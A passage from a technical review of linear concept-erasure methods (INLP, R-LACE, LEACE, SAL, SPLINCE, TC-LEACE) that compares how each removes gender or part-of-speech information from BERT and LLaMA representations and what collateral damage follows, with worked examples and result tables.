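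Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, which makes it hard to attribute its effect to the loss of the tags. Their random control removed only 18 directions, which is suitable for LEACE but far too few for INLP. Elazar and colleagues had used a matched control in their own layer-by-layer test with INLP, and their result agrees with LEACE. After they subtracted the effect of random removal, erasing coarse parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. The INLP peak at layer 6 therefore probably reflects BERT's sensitivity to losing hundreds of dimensions there, whatever they contain.

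### The same number of directions at different prices

The comparison of R-LACE and INLP on the biographies tests whether removing the same number of directions always does about the same damage. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it on both BERT as released and a version fine-tuned to predict professions. In each case they reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions, removed 1 or 100 directions, and refitted the profession classifier. The table gives gender accuracy followed by profession accuracy.

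| | BERT as released | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.3 / 79.1 | 96.9 / 85.1 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 / 78.9 | 54.6 / 85.1 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8 / 77.3 | 54.3 / 85.0 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 / 79.1 | 93.5 / 85.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 / 71.9 | 53.0 / 85.0 |

Removing 100 directions with INLP lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points in BERT as released, but by only about 0.1 points in fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning probably explains most of the difference. A linear classifier needs at most 27 directions to distinguish 28 professions, and fine-tuning strengthens the directions the classifier uses, so most of the others can be removed with little effect on accuracy. In BERT as released, information about profession is presumably spread across more directions, so INLP is more likely to remove some of it.

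R-LACE loses only 1.9 points on the same vectors when it removes 100 directions. Once it has removed the one direction that matters for gender, the choice of the other 99 makes little difference to its objective. INLP keeps removing directions that help a classifier predict gender, and these may well carry information about profession too.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with very different numbers of removed directions leaving profession accuracy almost the same. They computed a separate mean projection for the men and women in each of the 28 professions, so they removed at most 28 directions from BERT's vectors. Accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 74.7% after 300 rounds of INLP. Removing 28 precisely chosen directions can evidently do as much damage as removing 300 less precise ones. Their method makes the averages of men and women agree within every profession,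 which is stricter than making them agree overall.

Since the number of directions is such a poor guide, an eraser could choose them by what they contribute to the task. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, do this for language models fine-tuned to predict occupations from the biographies:

1. They split the model's final vectors into 20 components, for example by principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of high variance.
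2. They train a nonlinear classifier for gender and use the model's existing classifier for occupation.
3. They vary each component and measure how much each classifier's output changes. The score, called a total Sobol index, is the output variance that would remain on average if all the other components were fixed.
4. They delete the components with the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation, then retrain the occupation classifier.

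Varying the number of deleted components from 1 to 19 gives a curve of gender accuracy against lost occupation accuracy. Deleting principal components makes a new nonlinear classifier much less accurate at predicting gender, while occupation accuracy falls only slightly. LEACE and R-LACE hide gender better from linear classifiers, but nonlinear classifiers can still predict it.

TaCo removes far more dimensions than the components it deletes for their link to gender. It first keeps only 20 components, which discards 748 of the 768 dimensions in most of the models tested. Occupation accuracy survives this step, which is further evidence that a fine-tuned model needs few of its dimensions. Accuracy on other tasks might fall much more, but Jourdan and colleagues did not test it.

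Jourdan and colleagues also claim that no classifier can recover the deleted information. This is true of information found only in the deleted components, but the remaining components can still reveal gender, at least through what they encode about occupation. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a single component may carry information about both gender and occupation, in which case ranking the components cannot separate the two.

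*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also aims to prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept. The k − 1 bound offers no guarantee against these classifiers. The paper's method learns a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and this number controls the tradeoff between removing the concept and preserving other information.

For a later layer with fixed weights, we can write down what one direction costs. If the layer computes w·x and an orthogonal projection removes a direction v of length 1, the output changes by (w·v)(v·x). Apart from a constant shift, the size of this disturbance is

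(w·v)² × Var(v·x).

The damage from removing a direction depends on how strongly the layer's output responds to that direction and how much the data vary along it. If either is zero, removing the direction does no damage, and neither does removing a hundred such directions. Refitting the layer can make up for part of the loss if the remaining dimensions carry the same information.

In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted from BERT and used 60 rounds of INLP each time to erase the distinction between one part of speech and all the others. Word prediction accuracy, originally 57.0%, fell by 1.0 point when they erased the distinction for adjectives and by 5.9 points when they erased it for determiners. Removing random directions instead lowered it by at most 0.9 points.

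Concepts with many classes tend to require removing more directions, up to 44 for 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags compared with one for a two-valued gender label. Even among these concepts, the number of directions is a poor guide to the damage. In the comparison by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE removed about as many directions for 41 dependency labels as for the 45 tags, but word prediction lost 7.3 points for the dependency labels and 23.2 for the tags. The tags may be more useful to BERT for predicting words because they distinguish, for example, singular nouns from plural ones.

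## How erasure distorts the dimensions that remain

Two erasers that remove the same directions can still map the same biography to quite different representations, because they differ in range. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same one-dimensional kernel when the concept has two values, so comparing them isolates the damage caused by differences in range. SPLINCE (Holstege et al., 2025) is the covariance-preserving method mentioned above under its earlier name, SPLICE.

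### Three formulas for removing one direction

Let a be the covariance of the representation with gender, Cov(x, z), and b its covariance with profession, Cov(x, y). Let μ be the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the coordinates. All three erasers subtract some multiple of a from each vector:

r(x) = x − t(x) · a.

The number t(x) measures how far x lies along the gender direction. To guard gender, t(x) must rise by exactly 1 whenever we add a to x, so that the edit cancels the addition. Many rules satisfy this condition, and the three methods use different ones:

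SAL: t(x) = aᵀ(x − μ) / aᵀa

LEACE: t(x) = aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / aᵀΣ⁻¹a

SPLINCE: t(x) = a*ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / a*ᵀΣ⁻¹a, where a* = a − b · (bᵀΣ⁻¹a) / (bᵀΣ⁻¹b).

SAL uses the ordinary dot product. LEACE inserts Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway. SPLINCE uses the same weighting as LEACE but first takes out of a the part that it shares with b. (Subtracting μ in the SAL formula makes the three easier to compare and only shifts all the results by a constant.)

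For concepts with more than two values, the cross-covariance matrix Σ_xz takes the place of a. *LEACE* gives the general formula for its method as

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz.

### A worked example

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, centred on zero, with variances of 4 and 1. Its covariance with gender is a = (1, 0.5) and its covariance with profession is b = (0.4, 0.8). As before, positive labels stand for men and surgeons. One biography has the vector (−1, 1).

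LEACE edits this vector in three steps:

1. Whiten. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns (−1, 1) into (−0.5, 1). The gender direction turns from (1, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5), which is a diagonal.
2. Project. An orthogonal projection removes the diagonal by subtracting the average of the two coordinates, 0.25, from each of them. The result is (−0.75, 0.75).
3. Unwhiten. Multiplying each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (−1.5, 0.75).

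In the original space, the edit moves the vector parallel to (1, 0.5), and the edited vectors lie on a line parallel to (2, −1). These directions aren't perpendicular, so the projection is oblique even though its middle step was orthogonal.

SAL skips the first and third steps. It projects (−1, 1) orthogonally onto the line perpendicular to (1, 0.5), which gives (−0.6, 1.2).

SPLINCE whitens and unwhitens like LEACE but uses an oblique projection in between. In the whitened space, the task covariance is (0.2, 0.8). SPLINCE moves the vector along the diagonal until it reaches the line through the origin and (0.2, 0.8), which takes (−0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2). Unwhitening then gives (1, 2). With more than two dimensions, SPLINCE also leaves unchanged every whitened direction perpendicular to both the concept and the task, as LEACE does.

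| | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(x) | 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ | 0.5x₁ + x₂ | 1.33x₁ − 0.67x₂ |
| New position of (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) | (−1.5, 0.75) | (1, 2) |
| Mean squared distance moved | 3.4 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Task covariance, originally (0.4, 0.8) | (−0.24, 0.48) | (−0.6, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Squared task covariance kept | 36% | 56% | 100% |

All three outputs contain only the number 2x₂ − x₁, each written along a different line. But a later layer with fixed weights may respond to them differently. Suppose a high first coordinate slightly raises the layer's score for "surgeon". This was correct in the original vectors, where x₁ had a covariance of 0.4 with profession. SPLINCE keeps the covariance at 0.4, but it falls to −0.24 after SAL and −0.6 after LEACE, so the first coordinate then shifts the score in the wrong direction.

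LEACE keeps more of the task covariance than SAL by the measure in the last row, but the covariance it keeps is at a right angle to the original. The share of covariance kept measures only length, not direction, so it does not fully predict how a frozen layer will behave.

### Why the oblique projection moves vectors least

*LEACE* points out that a non-orthogonal projection can erase a concept with a smaller edit than an orthogonal one. Researchers used to assume that an eraser should be an orthogonal projection, because it sends each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But guardedness fixes only the eraser's kernel, so the subspace can also be chosen to make the edit smaller.

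In the formula r(x) = x − t(x) · a, every vector moves along a, and t(x) determines how far. The mean squared distance moved is therefore the squared length of a times the variance of t(x). In the example, this variance is 2.72 for SAL, 2 for LEACE and 7.56 for SPLINCE. LEACE has the smallest variance possible for any t(x) that guards gender. Measuring distance differently changes only the length of a, which is the same for all three erasers, so a single eraser can be optimal for many measures of distance.

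The same reasoning applies to a frozen classifier that computes the score w·x. The edit changes this score by t(x) · (w·a), apart from a constant, and w·a is the same for all erasers with this kernel. Among them, LEACE therefore causes the smallest mean squared change in the output of any linear layer. SPLINCE causes a larger change, but the change is uncorrelated with the task label. The better choice depends on whether it matters more to keep the layer's outputs close to their original values or to preserve their covariance with the task label.

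### When SPLINCE's two constraints conflict

SPLINCE imposes two constraints on the edited vectors:

Cov(r(x), z) = 0 and Cov(r(x), y) = Cov(x, y).

SPLINCE moves the vectors the least of all linear edits that satisfy both constraints, and Holstege and colleagues proved that this solution is unique. When a and b are orthogonal in the whitened space (bᵀΣ⁻¹a = 0), a* equals a and SPLINCE is the same as LEACE.

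The constraints cannot both hold if a and b are parallel, because any linear edit that sends a to zero also sends b, a multiple of a, to zero. With more labels, the problem arises whenever some direction of task covariance is a linear combination of the directions of concept covariance.

He and colleagues show when this would happen in practice by splitting the covariance of the vectors with gender into two parts. The first is the average covariance with gender among people of the same profession. The second comes from differences between professions and is parallel to b. If biographies revealed gender only through profession, the first part would be zero and a would be parallel to b. SPLINCE therefore has no solution for a representation that encodes the concept only through the task.

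A solution still exists near this limit, but it stretches the vectors enormously. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the total variance rises from 4 to about 25 at a correlation of 0.8, about 400 at 0.95, and about 10,000 at 0.99. A later layer would then receive vectors much longer than those it was trained on.

### Why refitting removes the difference

Under the equivalence theorem of Holstege and colleagues, the choice of range doesn't affect the predictions of an unregularized linear classifier refitted after the projection, as long as the kernel stays the same.

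If P and Q are projections with the same kernel, then for any vector x, the difference x − Qx lies in that kernel. P sends this difference to zero, so Px = PQx. A linear classifier with weights w on Px therefore gives the same output as one with weights Pᵀw on Qx, since (Pᵀw)·Qx = w·PQx = w·Px. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, so both sets of vectors allow the same predictions. Training on either set leads to the same prediction as long as the loss has a unique best one. It may not have one if there are too few examples or if a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. In the second case, the loss of a logistic regression keeps falling as its weights grow.

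In the worked example, the new classifier only has to rescale the number s = 2x₂ − x₁. SAL places s along the direction (−0.2, 0.4), LEACE along (−0.5, 0.25) and SPLINCE along (0.33, 0.67). With suitable weights, the classifier can recover s from any of these three directions.

But the weights differ in size, so regularization breaks the equivalence. The smallest weights that produce a score equal to s have a squared length of 5 after SAL, 3.2 after LEACE and 1.8 after SPLINCE. A classifier with a penalty on squared weights will therefore make more use of s after SPLINCE. This can change the predictions in a vector of 768 numbers, where s is one of many features the classifier can use. Whitening the edited vectors before fitting the classifier would remove SPLINCE's advantage, because the outputs of two erasers with the same kernel would then differ only by a rotation, which does not affect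 the length of the weights.

The choice of range thus matters only when the new classifier has a penalty on its weights or when the later layers stay frozen.

### Results on the biographies

Holstege and colleagues measured how much covariance with the task remains after erasure on the biographies when being a professor and being male are correlated. When the two labels agree for 90% of the people, LEACE keeps 0.07 of the squared task covariance, or about 26% of the covariance's original length, and SAL keeps 0.001, or about 3% of the length. SPLINCE keeps all of the covariance by construction.

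This difference helps explain why SPLINCE's advantage grew with the correlation in the earlier results, where the classifier was refitted with regularization. A penalty on the weights makes a signal much harder to use when it has shrunk to 3% of its former length. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how strong a penalty the researchers choose.

Using all 28 professions with the natural correlations, they also tested the original profession classifier without retraining it:

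| | Frozen accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.3% |
| SAL | 78.4% |
| LEACE | 81.1% |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% |

SAL loses 2.9 points, while the other two methods lose 0.2. Refitting the classifier removes the differences, so nearly all of SAL's extra loss came from the position of the vectors rather than from missing information. This is a clear reason to avoid SAL here if the later layers will stay fixed.

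The same table gives no reason to prefer SPLINCE to LEACE. Gender is only moderately related to most of the 28 professions, and the frozen classifier still works when the edit is small. The argument for SPLINCE applies to settings where the concept and the task are much more strongly correlated.

### Stereotypes and factual gender in Llama models

One such setting is the gender of people in text. A language model relies on a stereotype when it completes a sentence about a nurse with "she", but on the word's meaning when it completes one about a king with "he". Erasing the stereotype may also weaken the factual association, as happened in the earlier experiments on "matriarch" and "woman".

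Holstege and colleagues tested this on several Llama models, a family of language models from Meta. They used a regression to separate two influences on a model's preference for "he" or "she", namely the gender stereotype attached to a word and the gender it factually implies. Each influence gets a coefficient, and a larger coefficient means that the model relies on it more. The stereotype is the concept to erase and factual gender is the task to protect, so an ideal edit would reduce the first coefficient and leave the second alone. Because the three erasers have the same kernel, they remove the same stereotype direction, and the factual coefficient shows what each does to the rest. For Llama 2 7B, it was as follows:

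| | Factual coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.7 | |
| SAL | 5.9 | −62% |
| LEACE | 12.1 | −23% |
| SPLINCE | 24.3 | +55% |

SPLINCE prevents the loss of factual gender information, but it raises the coefficient well above its original value, as it often did in the other models. This changes how the model uses factual gender. LEACE comes closest to preserving the original use in this model, and SPLINCE leaves the coefficient more than twice as far from its original value as LEACE does.

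The two-coordinate example suggests why SPLINCE overshoots. Suppose a frozen layer reads only the second coordinate, x₂ = y + noise, so that its output depends on profession with a coefficient of 1 and does not depend on gender at all. At a correlation of 0.8, each eraser replaces x₂ with a multiple of x₂ − 0.8x₁. Since x₁ is gender plus noise, the output then depends on the two labels as follows:

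| | Coefficient for profession | Coefficient for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 0 |
| SAL | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.68 | −0.54 |
| SPLINCE | 2.78 | −2.22 |

The erasers rank in the same order by their coefficients for profession as by their factual coefficients in Llama. Each eraser makes the output depend negatively on gender, which lowers the output's covariance with profession because gender and profession are correlated. SPLINCE keeps this covariance at its original value of 1, so it has to raise the coefficient for profession to compensate. The output therefore relies more on profession than it did before erasure, even though its covariance with profession is unchanged.

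The same mechanism could operate in Llama if words with a factual gender tend to carry the matching stereotype and if the preference for "he" or "she" depends roughly linearly on the edited vectors. Holstege and colleagues' results don't establish that this is the cause. But overshooting can arise from the arithmetic alone, and it should get worse as the correlation increases.

They also used WinoBias, a dataset of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The pronoun matches the stereotype for that occupation in half of the sentences and contradicts it in the other half. A model that relies on stereotypes does better on the first half, so the test shows whether an edit reduces this gap and whether the model can still work out whom the pronoun refers to.

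Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperforms the other erasers on this dataset, removing the protected attribute with little damage to the main task. However, its results get worse as they edit more layers. This may be because SPLINCE makes larger edits than LEACE, and each edited layer passes the disturbance on to the next. SPLINCE's guarantee applies to the covariance at the edited layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that they can still use the preserved information well.

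Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving task covariance should improve a model's performance. The available results fit a rough rule that SPLINCE helps when the correlation is strong enough for LEACE to shrink the task signal, but not so strong that SPLINCE has to stretch the vectors far outside their usual range. Nobody has determined where these limits lie for a given network.

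### Later comparisons

An independent comparison published in October 2026 found almost no difference in worst-group accuracy between SPLINCE and LEACE. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested seven erasers on four datasets: the Waterbirds images, a version of the biographies, tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, and the Jigsaw online comments. They took vectors from networks that they did not train further, reduced them to 128 dimensions, and compared worst-group accuracy among edits that left little linear leakage.

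| | Waterbirds | Biographies | Tweets | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 53.3 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.5 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Disentangling, then SPLINCE | 74.2 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 60.6 |

SPLINCE and LEACE have the same worst-group accuracy on three datasets, and LEACE is half a point ahead on the biographies. The equivalence theorem predicts this for classifiers refitted with little or no regularization. On Waterbirds, preserving the task covariance did not prevent a 43-point fall in worst-group accuracy. INLP, which removes a different set of directions, kept a worst-group accuracy of 27.9%, so the kernel evidently mattered more than the range.

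The last two rows come from a method that prepares the vectors before erasure. Pont and Garth measure how much a linear probe for the task improves on a constant guess, then apply LEACE to the unwanted concept and measure again. The relative drop is the interference between the concept and the task:

interference = 1 − (task score after erasing the concept) / (task score before).

They then train a transformation of the vectors that reduces the interference while preserving the task, and apply an eraser to the result. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points across all seven erasers and four datasets.

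An invertible linear transformation could not have produced this gain for a refitted, unregularized linear classifier, because the gender direction would move with the rest of the space and the eraser would remove the same information as before. Pont and Garth prove that such transformations leave one version of their measure unchanged. The gain must therefore come from transforming the space nonlinearly, from discarding dimensions, or from differences in how easily a classifier learns from the new vectors. Disentangling also raises worst-group accuracy well above that of the unedited vectors, so it does more than protect task information from the eraser. It appears to make classifiers rely less on the correlation.

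The transformation can change the vectors more freely than a projection can, including their number of dimensions, so it is easier to use with a new classifier than inside a frozen language model. Leakage in this comparison means what a linear probe can recover across the whole population. This gives little indication of what a nonlinear probe could recover, or what a probe could recover among people who share a task label.

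### What preserved covariance does not protect

SPLINCE does not escape the conflict that He and colleagues proved between hiding gender across the population and hiding it within each profession. For any linear edit that guards the concept, with a two-valued concept and task,

average covariance with gender within professions = −d × (task covariance after the edit),

where d is the share of men among surgeons minus the share of men among nurses. The average weights each profession by its size.

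SPLINCE keeps the task covariance at full length. If 90% of surgeons and 10% of nurses are men, the difference d is 0.8, so the covariance with gender within professions must be 0.8 times as long as the task covariance, with the opposite sign. A frozen classifier that scores vectors along the direction of the task covariance will therefore tend to give male surgeons lower scores than female surgeons. LEACE shrinks both covariances together, so the effect on a frozen classifier is smaller. A newly fitted, unregularized linear probe can identify gender within a profession equally well after either method.

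He and colleagues also calculate how this affects rankings. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it ranks a random surgeon above a random nurse 90% of the time within each gender, and the share of surgeons is 80 percentage points higher among men. If the scores must have the same average for men and women, the classifier will rank a male surgeon above a female nurse only 60% of the time, and a female surgeon above a male nurse 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that rankings within each gender stay the same, and it applies to any linear score on guarded vectors, including vectors edited with SPLINCE.

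Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), changes the kernel by applying the steps of LEACE to the representations' covariance with gender within each profession. The within-profession eraser in the earlier two-coordinate example works the same way. For two professions, TC-LEACE removes at most two directions. Fitting the eraser requires both concept and task labels, but the same map then applies to every vector without labels.

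He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on vectors from 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, information about the tube stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's level. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the gains were concentrated in the most strongly correlated pairs.

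Like any within-task eraser, this one still lets a linear probe predict the tube through the diagnosis. That is acceptable if the recipient of the vectors is meant to learn the diagnosis anyway, but not if the goal is to prevent any linear prediction of the tube.

SPLINCE, TC-LEACE and disentangling all need labels for the information they are meant to protect. Avitan and colleagues note that the other concepts in a representation are usually unknown, so it is hard to write a constraint that preserves them. SPLINCE can keep the covariance with profession exactly and still distort information about a person's education or nationality, and its larger edits increase that risk. LEACE needs no task labels. It makes the smallest edit that guards the concept, which offers some protection to unlabeled attributes but guarantees nothing about any particular one.

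## What happens to language modelling when a concept is removed at every layer

LEACE ensures that a concept can't be read linearly, but only at the layer it edits. Later layers are nonlinear and can make the concept linearly readable again. To keep a concept out of a whole language model, Belrose and colleagues edit the states at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. When they scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, all seven became much worse at predicting text, and three did worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies.

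### Fitting the erasers one after another

Concept scrubbing works through the network from bottom to top:

1. Feed labelled text into the model and collect the states that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these states and their labels, and edit the states with it.
3. Run the first layer on the edited states to get the states that enter the second layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to those, edit them, and continue in the same way up to the last layer.

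This gives one eraser per layer, and the model applies all of them whenever it processes new text. Labels are needed only to fit the erasers. Storing the states of every token between steps took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them saves that space, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Editing one layer changes the states that all later layers receive. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues warn that the simpler method of running the unedited model once, fitting an eraser to each layer separately, and applying them all together may not fully erase the concept.

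A small invented network shows how this happens. Its states have two coordinates. The first is −1 for nouns and +1 for verbs. The second is 0 for nouns, −1 for past-tense verbs and +1 for present-tense verbs, with equal numbers of past-tense and present-tense verbs. The next layer copies the first coordinate and replaces negative values of the second with 0, as a common type of artificial neuron does.

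| | Average noun | Average verb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the first layer | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Entering the second layer, nothing erased | (−1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Entering the second layer, first eraser on | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The first eraser deletes the first coordinate, which makes the noun and verb averages equal. But the verbs are still more spread out than the nouns, and the next layer turns this difference in spread into a difference in averages. An eraser fitted to the unedited network would remove the direction (2, 0.5), which is almost at a right angle to the new difference, so an orthogonal projection would leave 97% of that difference in place. An eraser fitted to the edited states removes the whole difference.

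The example also shows how damage can build up across layers. The second eraser deletes the only coordinate that still varies, which also erases the distinction between past and present tense. Each new eraser can remove directions that the eraser at the previous layer left intact.

Distortion can also accumulate across layers. Every layer receives states that differ from those it was trained on, so its output is slightly distorted, and the next eraser is fitted to that output. If each of 32 layers passed on 98% of some useful signal, only 52% would be left at the end. LEACE changes the states as little as possible at each layer, given that layer's input, but this does not minimise the change over the whole network.

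Belrose and colleagues write that applying INLP to several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. They attribute this to the collateral damage that Kumar, Tan and Sharma had demonstrated, but give no measurements. Their claim is plausible because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions even in their test at a single layer of BERT.

### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

Belrose and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA and four of Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI. For each family, they took text from its training distribution or a close replica. They used about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to measure the loss. SpaCy, a standard language-processing program, assigned the part-of-speech tags automatically, so some are presumably wrong.

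They edited the input of each layer just after normalization, a step that rescales the states. They repeated the procedure with SAL, which removes every direction that covaries with the tags. As a random-subspace control, they removed the same number of random directions, drawing new ones for each batch of text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
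|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues label these figures perplexity, but perplexity normally means the exponential of the loss, so a reader who takes the label literally would badly misjudge the damage. For LLaMA 7B, a loss of 0.69 bits per byte is a perplexity of 1.6 per byte, and a loss of 1.73 bits per byte is a perplexity of 3.3.

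The size of the change is easier to see over a whole word. A short English word with its space is about six bytes. At 0.69 bits per byte, LLaMA 7B typically gives the correct six bytes a probability of about 1 in 18. This falls to about 1 in 1,300 with LEACE and about 1 in 700,000 with SAL. The frequency-only predictor, which ignores context, gives them about 1 in 170,000.

A language model's advantage over a baseline that uses only token frequencies comes from its use of context. LLaMA 7B keeps 53% of this advantage after LEACE, LLaMA 30B keeps 41%, and Pythia 1.4B keeps 21%. The other three Pythia models do worse than the baseline. The worst is Pythia 6.9B, whose use of context has become so misleading that its loss is 3.57, compared with 2.66 for the baseline. After SAL, all seven models do worse than the baseline.

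A model that predicts real text less well than token frequencies alone is very unlikely to write fluently, since text drawn from those frequencies is a random string of words. However, the experiment measured only how well the edited models predict existing text and did not assess what they write. A loss better than the token-frequency baseline does not guarantee fluency either. At 1.73 bits per byte, the edited LLaMA 7B is far worse than the unedited Pythia 160M, the smallest model in the comparison.

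### How much of the loss shows reliance

Belrose and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The random control partly supports this conclusion, since it barely changed the loss in any model except the smallest, Pythia 160M. That exception makes sense because the model's states have only 768 dimensions, so removing the same number of directions takes away a larger share of the space.

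But this control is weak because random directions carry little of the variance, as earlier comparisons showed. It also removes the same random directions at every layer, while the part-of-speech erasers can remove different directions at each layer. The control shows that not every edit of this rank ruins the model, but it doesn't test how much damage an edit would do if it moved the states equally far along directions unrelated to grammar.

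The comparison with SAL is more informative because, at the first layer, SAL and LEACE receive the same states and remove the same directions, and therefore the same linear information about part of speech. Yet SAL's final loss is 0.60 (Pythia 6.9B) to 1.51 (LLaMA 7B) bits per byte higher than LEACE's. Most of this extra loss must come from how SAL treats the rest of the vector. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated the models' reliance on part of speech if they had used only SAL.

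Part of the gap may arise because LEACE restores the average state after the projection, while this version of SAL does not. Suppose the states average 10 along a removed direction and range from 9 to 11. If that direction is uncorrelated with the others, LEACE sets every state to 10 along it, while SAL sets every state to 0, which is outside the range the next layer was trained on. A refitted classifier can adjust to a constant shift, but a frozen nonlinear network can't. SAL's worse results are usually attributed to its orthogonal projection. Restoring the average in SAL too would show how much of the gap is due to the projection itself.

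The experiment also doesn't rule out collateral damage from LEACE, although its loss is lower than SAL's. LEACE raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 bits per byte. Some of that increase reflects the model's use of part of speech, and some probably reflects information tied to part of speech. Determiners and pronouns, for example, are also short and very frequent words, so an eraser that equalises the averages of all the tags will also remove some information about length and frequency. The rest of the increase comes from 32 layers working on distorted inputs. The experiment measures only the total, so a perfect eraser might have raised the loss by 1 bit per byte or by 0.3.

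The same doubt applies to the trend across model sizes. In LLaMA, the increase in bits per byte under LEACE grows from 1.04 to 1.18 to 1.34 as the models get larger. Larger models may depend more on part of speech, but they also have more layers (32, 40 and 60) over which damage can accumulate. In Pythia, the increase has no steady relation to size (1.89, 1.55, 2.93 and 2.58, from smallest to largest). It seems unlikely that the 6.9B model relies on part of speech almost twice as much as the 1.4B model trained on the same data.

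The increase in loss could also understate how much the models rely on part-of-speech information. LEACE removes only linear information, so the models may still use any part-of-speech information they encode nonlinearly. The increase is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on reliance.

Two further experiments would help show how much of the increase in loss comes from distortion. One would give the model the correct part-of-speech tags back, as in amnesic probing. The other would leave the erasers in place and train the rest of the network further, so that it can adapt to its new inputs. Any part of the increase that this training removed would have come from distortion, unless the network had learned to encode part of speech nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues raise that possibility when they suggest building scrubbing into training. They also call for tests on much narrower concepts,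 with measures of behaviour as well as loss.

### Which abilities any damage removes first

If part of the loss under scrubbing is general damage, it may resemble the damage that other disturbances cause. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, studied which capabilities such disturbances destroy first. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing whole layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda and SparseGPT, which delete the weights that seem least important, and GPTQ, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

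Wang and Bagci then gave the models 16 short-answer tasks with 300 questions each, including doing sums, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering exam questions. Every task came in four formats. The model had to choose among candidate answers, write the bare answer, write it inside a JSON template (a common data format), or write it twice. They evaluated more than 1,100 damaged conditions in all and registered their main predictions in advance.

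They describe the decline of each ability with one formula:

share of ability left = exp(−n × h),

where chance performance counts as 0 and the intact model's performance as 1. The number h is the strength of the damage and is the same for all abilities. The number n is the fragility of one ability in one format. If one ability has twice the fragility of another, it will be down to 25% when the other is at 50%. For the random damages other than layer removal, this formula explained 87% to 95% of the variation within a model.

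Within a model, the abilities failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. The median correlation between task fragilities was 0.90 for two different random damages and 0.875 for random damage and compression. The order was also similar across models under Wanda and SparseGPT, with correlations above 0.92. Under GPTQ, the correlation across models was only 0.095, although the order within each model held reasonably well.

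Three properties predicted what failed first:

- **The answer margin.** Tasks fail earlier if the intact model gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the best wrong one. The correlation between margin and robustness was between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the model.
- **How common the answer is.** Among facts that the intact model knew, those with rare answers disappeared first. For capital cities, the correlation between survival and how often the city and country appear together in a large text collection was 0.42.
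- **The format.** Under random damage, the median fragility was 1.5 times as high for writing the bare answer as for choosing it, 2.5 times as high in the JSON template, and 8 times as high for writing the answer twice.

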